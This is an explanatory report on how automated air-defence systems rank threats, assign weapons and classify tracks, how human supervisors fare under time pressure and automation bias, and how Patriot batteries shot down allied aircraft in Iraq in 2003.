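**Tⱼ = V₁Tⱼ₁ + V₂Tⱼ₂ + … + VₙTⱼₙ**

Here Tⱼ is the overall threat value of aircraft j at a given moment, and n is the number of defended places. V₁ is the priority of the first place, V₂ that of the second, and so on. Commanders set these priorities in advance, and they add up to 1. Tⱼ₁ is the threat that aircraft j poses to the first place, from 0 to 1, on one chosen measure, such as how long the aircraft needs to get there or how directly it is heading that way.

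Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airfield has a priority of 0.7 and a bridge 0.3. One aircraft scores 0.4 against the airfield and 0.9 against the bridge. Weighted by priority, its total is 0.28 + 0.27 = 0.55. A second aircraft scores 0.8 and 0.1, for a total of 0.59. The second ranks higher, although the first is the greater danger to the bridge.

The formula does not account for the chance that the aircraft is friendly. It ranks objects that an earlier step has labelled hostile or unknown, so a mislabelled airliner can receive a high score just by flying towards the airfield. Roux and van Vuuren proposed a more elaborate model that would estimate the probability of an attack, but it requires detailed knowledge of the enemy's weapons and tactics. They wanted operators to be able to switch such models off when the data were poor.

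Liebhaber and Feher describe an algorithm that copied experienced crews more closely. It checked the six main clues first and looked at others only if one of the six was unexpected. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of seventeen experienced people, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is respectable, but it measures agreement with human opinion, not with what the aircraft turned out to be. If the experts shared a mistake, the algorithm could repeat it and still score well.

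### Choosing a weapon

The patent *Knowledge based automatic threat evaluation and weapon assignment* describes a system that automatically runs a trial calculation of an interception when a threat index reaches a threshold. The system then recommends a set of weapons.

Starý and colleagues test whether a weapon can arrive in time by adding its reaction time to the distance divided by the interceptor's speed. The total must be shorter than the time to impact. A cruise missile flying at 280 metres a second from 20 kilometres away would hit in about 71 seconds. A short-range interceptor that takes 5 seconds to react and flies at 800 metres a second would need 30 seconds, so it could arrive in time. If the missile were only one kilometre away, it would hit in under 4 seconds, and the interceptor would be too late because it would need more than 6.

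According to Starý and colleagues, older systems typically deal with the closest threat first and use the first weapon that qualifies. This is quick but may fire an expensive missile at a cheap drone. Their alternative scores each pairing of weapon and target by adding the chance of a hit, the time remaining and the cost efficiency, each multiplied by a chosen weight. It then looks for the best set of pairings overall. In simulations with 20 attacking objects and 15 defending weapons, this method raised the expected number of interceptions from 5.9 to 6.5.

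Every object in the simulation was a real threat, so the gain is not evidence about mistaken identity. A better assignment method can even make a wrong label more dangerous, because it would assign the most suitable weapon to an airliner mistaken for a threat.

### Why Iron Dome has an easier calculation

An unguided rocket is much easier to assess. It has no pilot or steering, so once its motor burns out, gravity and air resistance determine the rest of its flight. A few seconds of good tracking are enough for a computer to estimate where it will land.

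In an invented example that ignores air resistance, a rocket is 2 kilometres up, rising at 200 metres a second and moving forwards at 300. It will stay in the air for another 49 seconds and land 14.7 kilometres further on. An error of 3 metres a second in the forward speed would move the predicted landing point by about 150 metres, which could matter at the edge of a town but not in the middle of a desert. Real software has to allow for drag and wind.

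The defenders want to know whether the rocket will hit something they value. They can predict this mostly from physics and hardly need to consider intent. A wrong prediction may waste an interceptor or let a rocket through, but it does not by itself put an aircrew in danger.

Joanna van der Merwe, writing for the think tank CEPA, explains that Iron Dome uses preset parameters to distinguish rockets from other objects before it judges whether a valued target is at risk. The machine-gun fire that set off the system in 2018 had passed this first check. Van der Merwe also describes how militants in Gaza looked for the limits of the parameters by using very large salvos, flights too short to intercept and loitering munitions. Because loitering munitions can circle and turn before attacking, predicting their landing point is of little use.

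### Why a good classifier can raise mostly false alarms

In crowded airspace, even an accurate classifier can also raise many false alarms, because harmless tracks far outnumber missiles. In an invented example, a classifier watches 10,000 harmless tracks and 10 missiles. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless tracks and correctly flags 99% of the missiles, it flags about 10 of each, so about half of its alarms are wrong.

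Both error rates are low, and the false alarms are numerous only because harmless tracks outnumber missiles by a thousand to one. An operator told that the system is "99% accurate" might reasonably trust an alarm that is no more likely to be right than wrong.

Engineers can require stronger evidence before the classifier raises an alarm, but a stricter threshold also makes it miss more missiles. The table applies three invented thresholds to the same objects in the sky.

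| Setting | Harmless tracks flagged | Missiles flagged | Missiles missed | Alarms that are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loose: flags 1% of harmless tracks and 99.9% of missiles | 100 | 9.99 | 0.01 | 91% |
| Middle: flags 0.1% and 99% | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Strict: flags 0.01% and 90% | 1 | 9 | 1 | 10% |

Over ten such periods, the strict setting would miss ten missiles and the middle one would miss one. The better setting depends on what follows an alarm. If a crew has several minutes to investigate, false alarms mainly take up its attention. In automatic mode, an alarm may lead straight to a launch.

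The imbalance can be worse in a real war. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in Iraq in 2003 and nine engagements of ballistic missiles, a ratio it rounded to 4,000 to 1. At the middle setting's invented rates, which are not Patriot's, a classifier would flag 41 friendly flights and about nine missiles as threats. The board thought that the roughly 60 batteries in the field had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft.

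A second check helps if it can fail independently of the first. Querying a dead transponder five times gives hardly any more information than querying it once. A flight plan or a different radar might add some, as long as it is not affected by the same mistake.

If the middle setting were used at a base under rocket fire, with the surrounding airspace closed, ten harmless tracks and ten rockets would produce 0.01 false alarms and 9.9 correct ones. Almost every alarm would be correct, even though the classifier is no better than before. The classifier would probably do even better in practice, because few aircraft fly like a rocket in free fall.

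### Classifiers that learn from examples

With a written rule, an engineer chooses the speed or height at which a label changes. A machine-learned classifier is trained on examples that people have labelled. A program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers mostly match those labels. Even a small network may have 150,000 such numbers, and a reviewer cannot find a rule to check by reading them. Reviewers therefore depend more on testing, which makes the choice of test more important.

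Public tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern drones, birds and ordinary photographs. Their percentages do not apply to missile batteries, although the same kinds of error might occur there.

Learning can greatly improve detection. *EchoHawk* (Shulman, 2026) compared two ways of recognising drones by sound. One classifier used features designed by a person, and the other was a neural network that learned from images of the sound's frequencies. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of clips without a drone, the first detected 72.3% of the drone clips and the network detected 93.8%. Allowing 5% false alarms raised the network's detection rate to 96.8%, and allowing 10% raised it to 97.5%. Each clip lasted one second, so even at the 1% setting, an hour of similar clips without a drone would produce about 36 false alarms.

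Shulman also found that splitting the data at random could inflate test results. The public recordings came cut into short pieces, so neighbouring pieces of one recording could end up in both the training set and the test set. A classifier might then recognise the background instead of the drone. When Shulman kept all the pieces of each recording in the same set, the simpler classifier's detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 93.7% to 87.5%. A defence ministry could make the same mistake if it randomly split radar data from a few trial flights.

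Unfamiliar objects are a more serious problem. *AirGuard* (2026) tested a network that distinguishes drones from birds in simulated radar data. The network was right 99.37% of the time when its training covered all fifteen types of drone and bird in the test. When trained on only two four-rotor drones, a crow and an eagle, it classified a much larger eight-rotor aircraft as a bird 95.5% of the time and a six-rotor drone as a bird 33% of the time. It could answer only "drone" or "bird", so it could not report that an object was new.

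Adding the two unfamiliar aircraft and a kingfisher to the training data largely corrected those errors. But the network now mistook a small drone for a bird nearly 12% of the time, although it had recognised that drone almost perfectly after the first training. More varied training data helps, but good results on one set of unfamiliar objects do not guarantee good results on another.

Field conditions also cause errors. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a camera system that protects birds of prey near wind turbines. It mistook other objects for birds in 1.1% of cases, but the rate rose markedly when the researchers included paragliders, which can resemble birds from some angles. A survey of anti-drone research, *Securing the Skies* (2025), reports one detection method that scored 0.970 out of a possible 1 on one set of videos and 0.498 on another, so the first score alone would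 be a poor basis for choosing a system.

One remedy is to let the classifier answer "unknown". *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) defines the task as labelling known types correctly while rejecting all others. But in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) tested methods that adjust a classifier to degraded images as it works, and found that they struggled to classify known objects accurately while also rejecting unknown ones. Uncertainty measures may also fail when a new object closely resembles a familiar one, according to *Known Meets Unknown* (2025).

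Written rules also misclassify unfamiliar objects, but an engineer can often predict which ones by reading the rule. Even when a system labels a track "unknown", its designers must still decide whether it should fire. An automatic system that never fires on unknown tracks will fail to stop new kinds of missile, but if it treats them all as hostile, it will eventually fire at an aircraft that is unknown only because it was missing from the training data.

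## Can a human supervisor catch the machine's mistakes?

A system will sometimes mislabel a track, whatever threshold its designers choose. Armed forces rely on human supervisors to catch these errors before the weapon fires, or at least before an interceptor reaches its target.

Supervision starts before any track appears, when a commander limits what the system may attack, where, and for how long. Once the system is running, somebody has to notice that a track looks wrong, check it against other evidence and stop the engagement.

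### What each step needs

To set limits, a commander must know what could meet the system's criteria and what is likely to pass by. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that, before switching the system on, the commander should assess every strike it might make throughout the area and period in which it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. This is manageable for a ship in mid-ocean but harder for a battery beside an airport, where the commander has to allow for every scheduled airliner, including delayed flights.

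An operator needs situation awareness to notice a wrong track, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what it will do next. These three kinds of knowledge can fail separately. An operator may see that a track is climbing steadily but not recognise it as a departing airliner, and so may not expect it to turn onto an air route.

To check the machine's identification, a supervisor needs evidence that the machine has not already used. Bode and Watts want operators to have other sources, such as separate intelligence. They quote the manufacturer Thales, which says an infrared camera for its Crotale system shows whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone when the radar shows only that something is flying. This is a sales claim, and cloud can block the camera's view, but the camera does not share the radar's faults.

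Operators also have to notice when information is missing. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* warn that quick, automatic thinking builds a coherent story from the available evidence and ignores what is absent. In their example, a man firing a rifle looks like an enemy until someone looks around and sees the wolf hunting his goats. An approaching track that does not answer an IFF query can also look like an enemy, and the screen may not show that a flight plan is missing.

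To stop an engagement, a supervisor needs time and a working control. How late they can intervene depends on the weapon. An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), but nobody can stop a shell once it has been fired.

### The time budget

A missile flying just above the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is quite close. The distance at which a radar can first see it is roughly:

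**d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)**

Here d is the distance in kilometres, h₁ is the radar's height in metres and h₂ is the missile's. From a height h, the line of sight touches the Earth's surface at a distance of √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers use a radius a third larger than the real one, or about 8,500 kilometres. This gives 4.12√h₁ kilometres for the radar and 4.12√h₂ kilometres for the missile, and d is the sum of the two.

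A radar 20 metres above the water can therefore detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. If the ship has to destroy the missile at least 2 kilometres away, the defenders have about 85 seconds to do so if the missile flies at 300 metres a second, and about 28 seconds if it flies at 900.

The crew gets only part of that time. Suppose the system takes six seconds to react and the ship's interceptor averages 800 metres a second. Intercepting a missile 2 kilometres away then takes 8.5 seconds, including 2.5 seconds of flight. A cautious captain will also want time for a second shot in case the first misses. The fast missile covers nearly 8 kilometres in 8.5 seconds, so the first interception has to happen almost 10 kilometres out.

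| Time available | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---:|---:|
| From first sight until the missile is 2 km away | 85 s | 28 s |
| Left for the crew if the ship fires once | 77 s | 20 s |
| Left for the crew if there must be time for a second shot | 65 s | 2 s |

These figures are generous, because they assume that the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon and that the computer labels it at once. Even so, a crew facing one slow missile has time to ask a question or two and give an order. Against the fast missile, a captain who wants a second shot has two seconds, which is too little time to check anything. If eight slow missiles arrive together and one officer must approve each shot separately, the officer has 77 seconds for all of them, or less than ten per missile.

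Doubling the radar's height to 40 metres extends its view to about 35 kilometres, but this adds less than nine seconds of warning against the fast missile.

Crews usually have much more time with aircraft. The same radar, at a height of 20 metres, could in principle detect an airliner flying at 1,000 metres from almost 150 kilometres away, or about ten minutes at 250 metres a second. The crew loses most of this time if the airliner takes off nearby or the battery's radar has a short range. The time varied widely in the mistakes Bode and Watts studied. The captain of the Vincennes had about four minutes in 1988, the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about one minute, and the Iranian crew near Tehran in 2020 reportedly had about ten seconds.

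### What the reported reaction times mean

Bode and Watts give a reaction time of around six seconds for five short-range systems: the Crotale, Kashtan-M, Goalkeeper, Rapier and Pantsir. The much longer-range Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds. For the Tor-M1, the type that shot down the airliner near Tehran, they cite a minimum of eight seconds, but that figure comes from a website about military equipment. Human Rights Watch reported that Mantis can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away. All these numbers are rough, and Bode and Watts call their catalogue indicative rather than definite.

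Bode and Watts give figures for automatic mode and ask whether anyone could deliberate meaningfully in six seconds. That is a fair question about automatic mode, but in manual mode a faster machine leaves people more time. If engineers cut the machine's reaction time from ten seconds to six, the crew gains four seconds to think before it must give the order.

In automatic mode, the system fires without waiting for the crew to decide, so the supervisor can intervene only during the machine's reaction time and, if the weapon allows an abort, while the interceptor is in flight. Against the slow missile in the table, a crew in manual mode could take 77 seconds to decide, while a supervisor in automatic mode might have six seconds before launch. That difference results from the choice of mode, not the missile's speed, and a commander who faces only slow missiles, a few at a time, can choose manual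 mode instead.

### Attention and trust

Extra time helps little if the supervisor is not paying attention. After the Patriot accidents of 2003, Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who had worked on Patriot for decades, thought people were very bad at this kind of monitoring.

Bode and Watts, drawing on earlier research into human performance, write that supervision breaks down when operators have so little to do that they lose vigilance, or more than they can do competently. A missile crew may go from one condition to the other within a minute. Operators who no longer identify aircraft themselves may also lack a working understanding of how the machine does it, which makes its errors harder to recognise.

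Greater accuracy can make supervisors worse at catching a system's mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of research on automation bias by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors from this bias with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If engineers reduce the number of wrong labels, supervisors may therefore catch a smaller share of those that remain. The system may still be safer overall, but by less than the gain in accuracy suggests.

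False alarms, by contrast, make people trust a system less. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite research in which people distrusted a system more once it had failed, even if it was normally highly reliable. Their distrust may be reasonable if, as in the earlier example of crowded airspace, about half of the alarms are wrong. An operator who has seen five false alarms in a morning has good reason to doubt the sixth, but it may be a missile. Simply telling crews to trust the machine more, or less, would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

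Another difficulty is that in automatic mode, the system fires unless the supervisor acts to stop it. If the supervisor vetoes a launch and the threat turns out to be real, the crew may die because of that decision. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. This probably discourages vetoes even among operators who do not particularly trust the machine, although the research did not test missile crews.

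### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this kind of decision. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The participants looked at pictures of aeroplanes and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wing tip and tail.

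After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had either ten or seven seconds to judge each of ten more aeroplanes. The pictures hid some features partly or completely. In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey attributed the recommendation to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

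People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants were also about three percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds.

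However, switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The fall from 25% to 16% shows that the best-informed people relied less on AI, but they did not necessarily judge the aeroplanes better. Participants also had good reason to want help, since in practice they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, hardly better than tossing a coin.

### Do military cadets do better?

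In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture. Out of all trials in these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. The researchers also modelled only the trials with wrong advice, and estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

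The cadets were better at the task, identifying 77% correctly in practice against the public's 52%, and people who can identify an aeroplane themselves need less advice. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, so skill probably does not explain all of it. Military education may have helped, as the researchers suggest, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The public sample also came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when people had less experience of AI.

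Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public did so in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to dismiss a machine's output even when it is reliable. The figures probably exaggerate it, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change. The analysis includes 516 cadet trials, close to the 524 or so expected from 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about four rounds out of nine. The researchers say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

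The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's reputation. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it said testing was still under way, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, but in the experiment an adviser with a good description was no more likely to be right. A crew with the same habit would do well only if the army described its equipment honestly.

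### From the survey to the control room

The 8% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often missile crews accept a wrong label. Real crews train on their equipment, work in teams and can often call another unit, which should help. But they also get tired, frightened or bored in ways a twelve-minute survey cannot reproduce. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. Testing crews with recent experience of a particular air defence system would be even more useful.

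The order of events in the experiments may matter more than who took part. Participants made their own judgement before seeing the machine's, and their answer stood unless they changed it. In automatic mode, the machine judges first and fires unless the supervisor intervenes. People who rarely abandon their own answer for a wrong recommendation might still fail to challenge a label that appeared before they had formed a view.

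Errors were also far more common in the test than they should be in service. A supervisor may see only correct labels for weeks before a wrong one appears, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people are less likely to catch such rare errors. Neither experiment could measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. An example is a supervisor who sees a high-confidence "hostile" label, receives no warning and lets the engagement proceed.

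For these reasons the surveys probably understate how often a lone supervisor in automatic mode would accept a wrong label. They show that this tendency varies between groups, so it may be possible to reduce it. Neither survey gives an error rate that a defence ministry could use in a risk assessment.

### Can limits set in advance replace the veto?

Critics such as Bode and Watts doubt that having a few seconds to veto the system's decision gives an operator meaningful control. They accept that limits on a system's targets and surroundings are important, but regard what the operator can do at the moment of firing as decisive. One writer they quote calls the operator a "form of ethical cover" for an almost wholly mechanical act.

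The opposing view is that people exercise control when they choose where, when and against what the system may fire. A legal argument in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (SIPRI and ICRC, 2020) gives this view some support. Under this argument, an attack begins when somebody activates the weapon, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is then in danger. The main human judgement would therefore have to come before activation. Some lawyers argue instead that the attack begins only when the system detects or selects a target, which would make each new track a separate attack for somebody to judge.

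On either interpretation, the commander may not legally leave the system unsupervised after switching it on, because the people responsible must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. SIPRI found that experts who disagreed about how far technology could replace human judgement still accepted the same minimum practical measures: limits on the weapon's settings, control over its surroundings, and some form of human interaction with it. They disagree mostly about how much the first two measures can make up for weak human interaction.

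Current practice relies heavily on the first two. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present. A person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. The ICRC adds that these restrictions do not work equally well everywhere. According to Bode and Watts, however, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots thought in 2020 that Iron Dome and the Phalanx both seemed to remain under meaningful human control, because they had tight limits, fired at munitions and allowed a human override.

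A good limit can prevent more mistakes than a brief chance to veto a shot. Suppose a captain lets a gun fire automatically only at objects below 50 metres. An airliner landing on the usual three-degree slope gets that low only in the last kilometre before the runway. The limit therefore excludes nearly all airliners without delaying the response to a missile.

The limit depends on the same radar that might have mislabelled the airliner. If the radar's angle is off by one degree, its height reading for an object 10 kilometres away is off by about 175 metres. An aircraft at 200 metres could then appear to be at 25 metres and meet the captain's criterion, much as the British Tornado met Patriot's criteria for a missile. A limit on place or time does not have this weakness, because the radar cannot mistake an aircraft for a missile if no aircraft are in the area.

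How much a veto helps also depends on how much harmless traffic is in the sky. Suppose a supervisor stops 90% of wrong engagements but also 5% of correct ones. In the crowded airspace of the earlier example, the system raises about ten false alarms and ten correct alarms. The supervisor prevents nine attacks on harmless aircraft and lets through half a missile on average, which most people would think worthwhile. At a base under rocket fire with the surrounding airspace closed, the same classifier raises 0.01 false alarms and about ten correct ones. The supervisor still lets through half a rocket on average but prevents fewer than 0.01 wrong engagements, so the base might be safer without a human veto.

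Critics are right that a veto of a few seconds is a poor safeguard. But a commander who switches on a gun in closed airspace for an hour still has some control over what it attacks, having made sure that there is almost nothing for it to hit except rockets. Such limits on where and when the gun operates are less effective if aircraft with people on board can meet its targeting criteria. If the missiles are slow and few, the crew can use manual mode and spend the available minute on checks. If the missiles are fast or numerous and airliners are still flying nearby, neither the limits nor the veto will reliably protect the airliners. In that case, the authorities can close the airspace, or the commander can switch off automatic mode and accept that more missiles will get through.

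## Why have Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets ten days apart, killing three airmen. Between the two incidents, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar. Much of the official investigation remains classified, but the published part explains fairly well how people who had the power to reject a misidentification failed to do so.

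Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, it had no assigned role against aircraft, though a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The crews who shot down the two jets thought they were firing at missiles because that was what their screens showed.

### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at nearly 18,000 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a board of inquiry's findings on the next minute.

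The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The track met all the computer's criteria for such a missile, and an IFF query got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. They launched, and their missile instantly killed both men in the Tornado. The ministry named them in *Operations in Iraq* as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

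According to CNAS, a Washington think tank, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, in which a person had to approve each engagement. Someone approved this one, so requiring human approval did not prevent the mistake.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The British board's figure of about a minute is probably more reliable. The board had witness statements from both countries and the Tornado's data recorder, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles. The two figures may also measure different intervals.

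An American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence and blamed the misidentification on the failure of the aircraft's transponder. The British board agreed that the transponder had failed, but listed seven other contributory factors, most of which concerned how the Americans had programmed, equipped and trained the battery.

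### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

The next day, 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, US Central Command said in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. This time the pilot misidentified the target, which the Defense Science Board wrote was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

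Much less evidence exists about what happened at the battery. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported, without citing a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If the report is true, nobody was watching the screen, so what the crew knew is irrelevant.

By then many pilots were afraid of Patriot. An article about the incident on the military news site Trench Art quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on aircrews who took evasive action and made frantic radio calls to get a Patriot radar to break its lock. One F-16 pilot said of the damaged radar, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more."

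### The Navy F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. The system could then select a target but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was near Karbala, in central Iraq, flying one of two F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery's own position. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which relied on a Central Command summary, says these matching reports made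 the operators "increasingly confident".

According to the Post, the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, however, the officer in charge at the centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the computers were in automatic mode, so a ready launcher would fire at once. The officer either did not know the computers were in that mode or had forgotten. One of the missiles destroyed the jet and killed White.

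*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the fullest description of what the crew saw on the screen. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had travelled with the battery that fired but left before the incident, so he relied on unnamed sources. They told him that the display showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery itself within seconds. The crew celebrated when the target disappeared from the screen.

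Investigators disagree about what the radars had detected. According to Central Command, operators mistook the jet itself for a missile. Hawley wrote in 2007 that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18, but in 2017 he described a false track caused by electromagnetic interference rather than a real object. The interceptor, a PAC-3, switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight. The F/A-18 happened to be where the seeker was searching for a ballistic missile.

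The causes may never be established. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders worked, and the Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes. An Army board nevertheless recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command centre, because it believed the available evidence should have led him to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this judgement relied on hindsight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

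### A system set up for a heavier attack

The Defense Science Board identified three main weaknesses. The encrypted IFF was unreliable, air defence systems exchanged information poorly, and Patriot combined a "largely automatic" operating procedure with crews who had learned to trust its software. The panel thought this approach would suit a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq.

The panel compared about 41,000 coalition flights with nine missile engagements. In a heavy attack, a crew that stops to question each track may run out of time. In Iraq, however, about 60 batteries together averaged one missile engagement every three days. Crews there had far more reason to doubt a missile symbol, and far fewer real missiles to deal with while they checked.

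However, the ratio did not give a crew any more time once a missile appeared. Commanders also feared chemical warheads, and Riggs attended briefings that predicted heavy chemical attacks in the area where White later died. An officer there could reasonably fear that hesitating would lead to many deaths.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. There was about one such shootdown per 20,000 flights. The share of engagements is more useful to an officer deciding whether to trust a launch recommendation, and the rate per flight to a pilot judging the danger. Even the rate per flight is less reassuring than it looks, since the Tornado was the only aircraft the Royal Air Force lost in the war.

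The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It did not blame the interceptors, which had worked well against the Iraqi missiles.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory why his crews had made these mistakes. He worried about what he called "absolute trust in automation". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, read the classified inquiries, interviewed specialists and watched crews train, and he concluded that the causes went back decades.

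The origin of Patriot's automatic mode was part of the problem. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that its logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There were few harmless objects at that height, and people would have accepted a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot works much lower, among ordinary aircraft. When the Army first fielded it, the instructions were not to use automatic mode at all. After the upgrades of the late 1980s, Patriot's apparent success against ballistic missiles in the Gulf War of 1991 convinced the Army that it could trust the mode.

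Hawley found that a series of tests had already exposed errors in how Patriot classified tracks. Engineers did not fully correct these errors, and crews' training and procedures did not cover them. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes but never tested whether they could.

Another warning was not passed on just before the invasion. Riggs described an internal Army report about a battery in Jordan that had picked up false missile tracks. John Pike of the think tank Global Security found the report online, where the Army had posted it by accident, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs saw the problem himself at a command post in Kuwait. When a missile symbol appeared, an employee of the manufacturer, Raytheon, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

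Hawley's other main finding was that the Army reduced both the training and the experience of its crews after 1991. Those who remained practised drills until they became routine, and passed their tests by doing them correctly. He wrote that Patriot's culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The Army's own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

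Other inquiries also found gaps in training. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other air traffic had "atrophied". The British board described the Tornado battery's crew as "fully trained", but added that their training had not focused on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. More of the same training would probably not have helped.

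Hawley had a stake in the question, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and had good reason to see the shootdowns as confirmation. He admits that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error people will make with such systems, but not how many or when. But the Defense Science Board and the British board were investigating for different reasons, and both also found that crews had learned to trust Patriot too readily.

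"Trusting the system without question" describes the Army's training better than it describes how every crew behaved. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks, but only two friendly aircraft were shot down. Although some of the false tracks appeared before the war or may never have required a launch, crews evidently did not fire at every missile symbol they saw.

### What could a supervisor have overcome?

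The three safeguards that failed in the Tornado shootdown were the computer's identification, the IFF and the human operator. They were not fully independent, although CNAS describes them that way. The computer used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for labelling the track a missile, and the British board found that a reply would have prevented the label. The operator then relied on the label, so the failure of the aircraft's transponder weakened all three safeguards.

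Supervisors at the battery could not have fixed the aircraft's transponder. The board thought the transponder's power supply had probably failed without any warning to the aircrew. A ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that the transponder answered any queries during the mission. The aircrew had procedures for flying without IFF, but could use them only if they knew it had failed.

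The battery's encrypted IFF query worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft in Iraq could answer. The board counted the missing codes as another contributory factor. They would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1, which would have been impossible after a complete power failure. A supervisor could have given less weight to the lack of a reply. A crew that knew the encrypted IFF's poor record would have had good reason to suspect a friendly aircraft with a fault.

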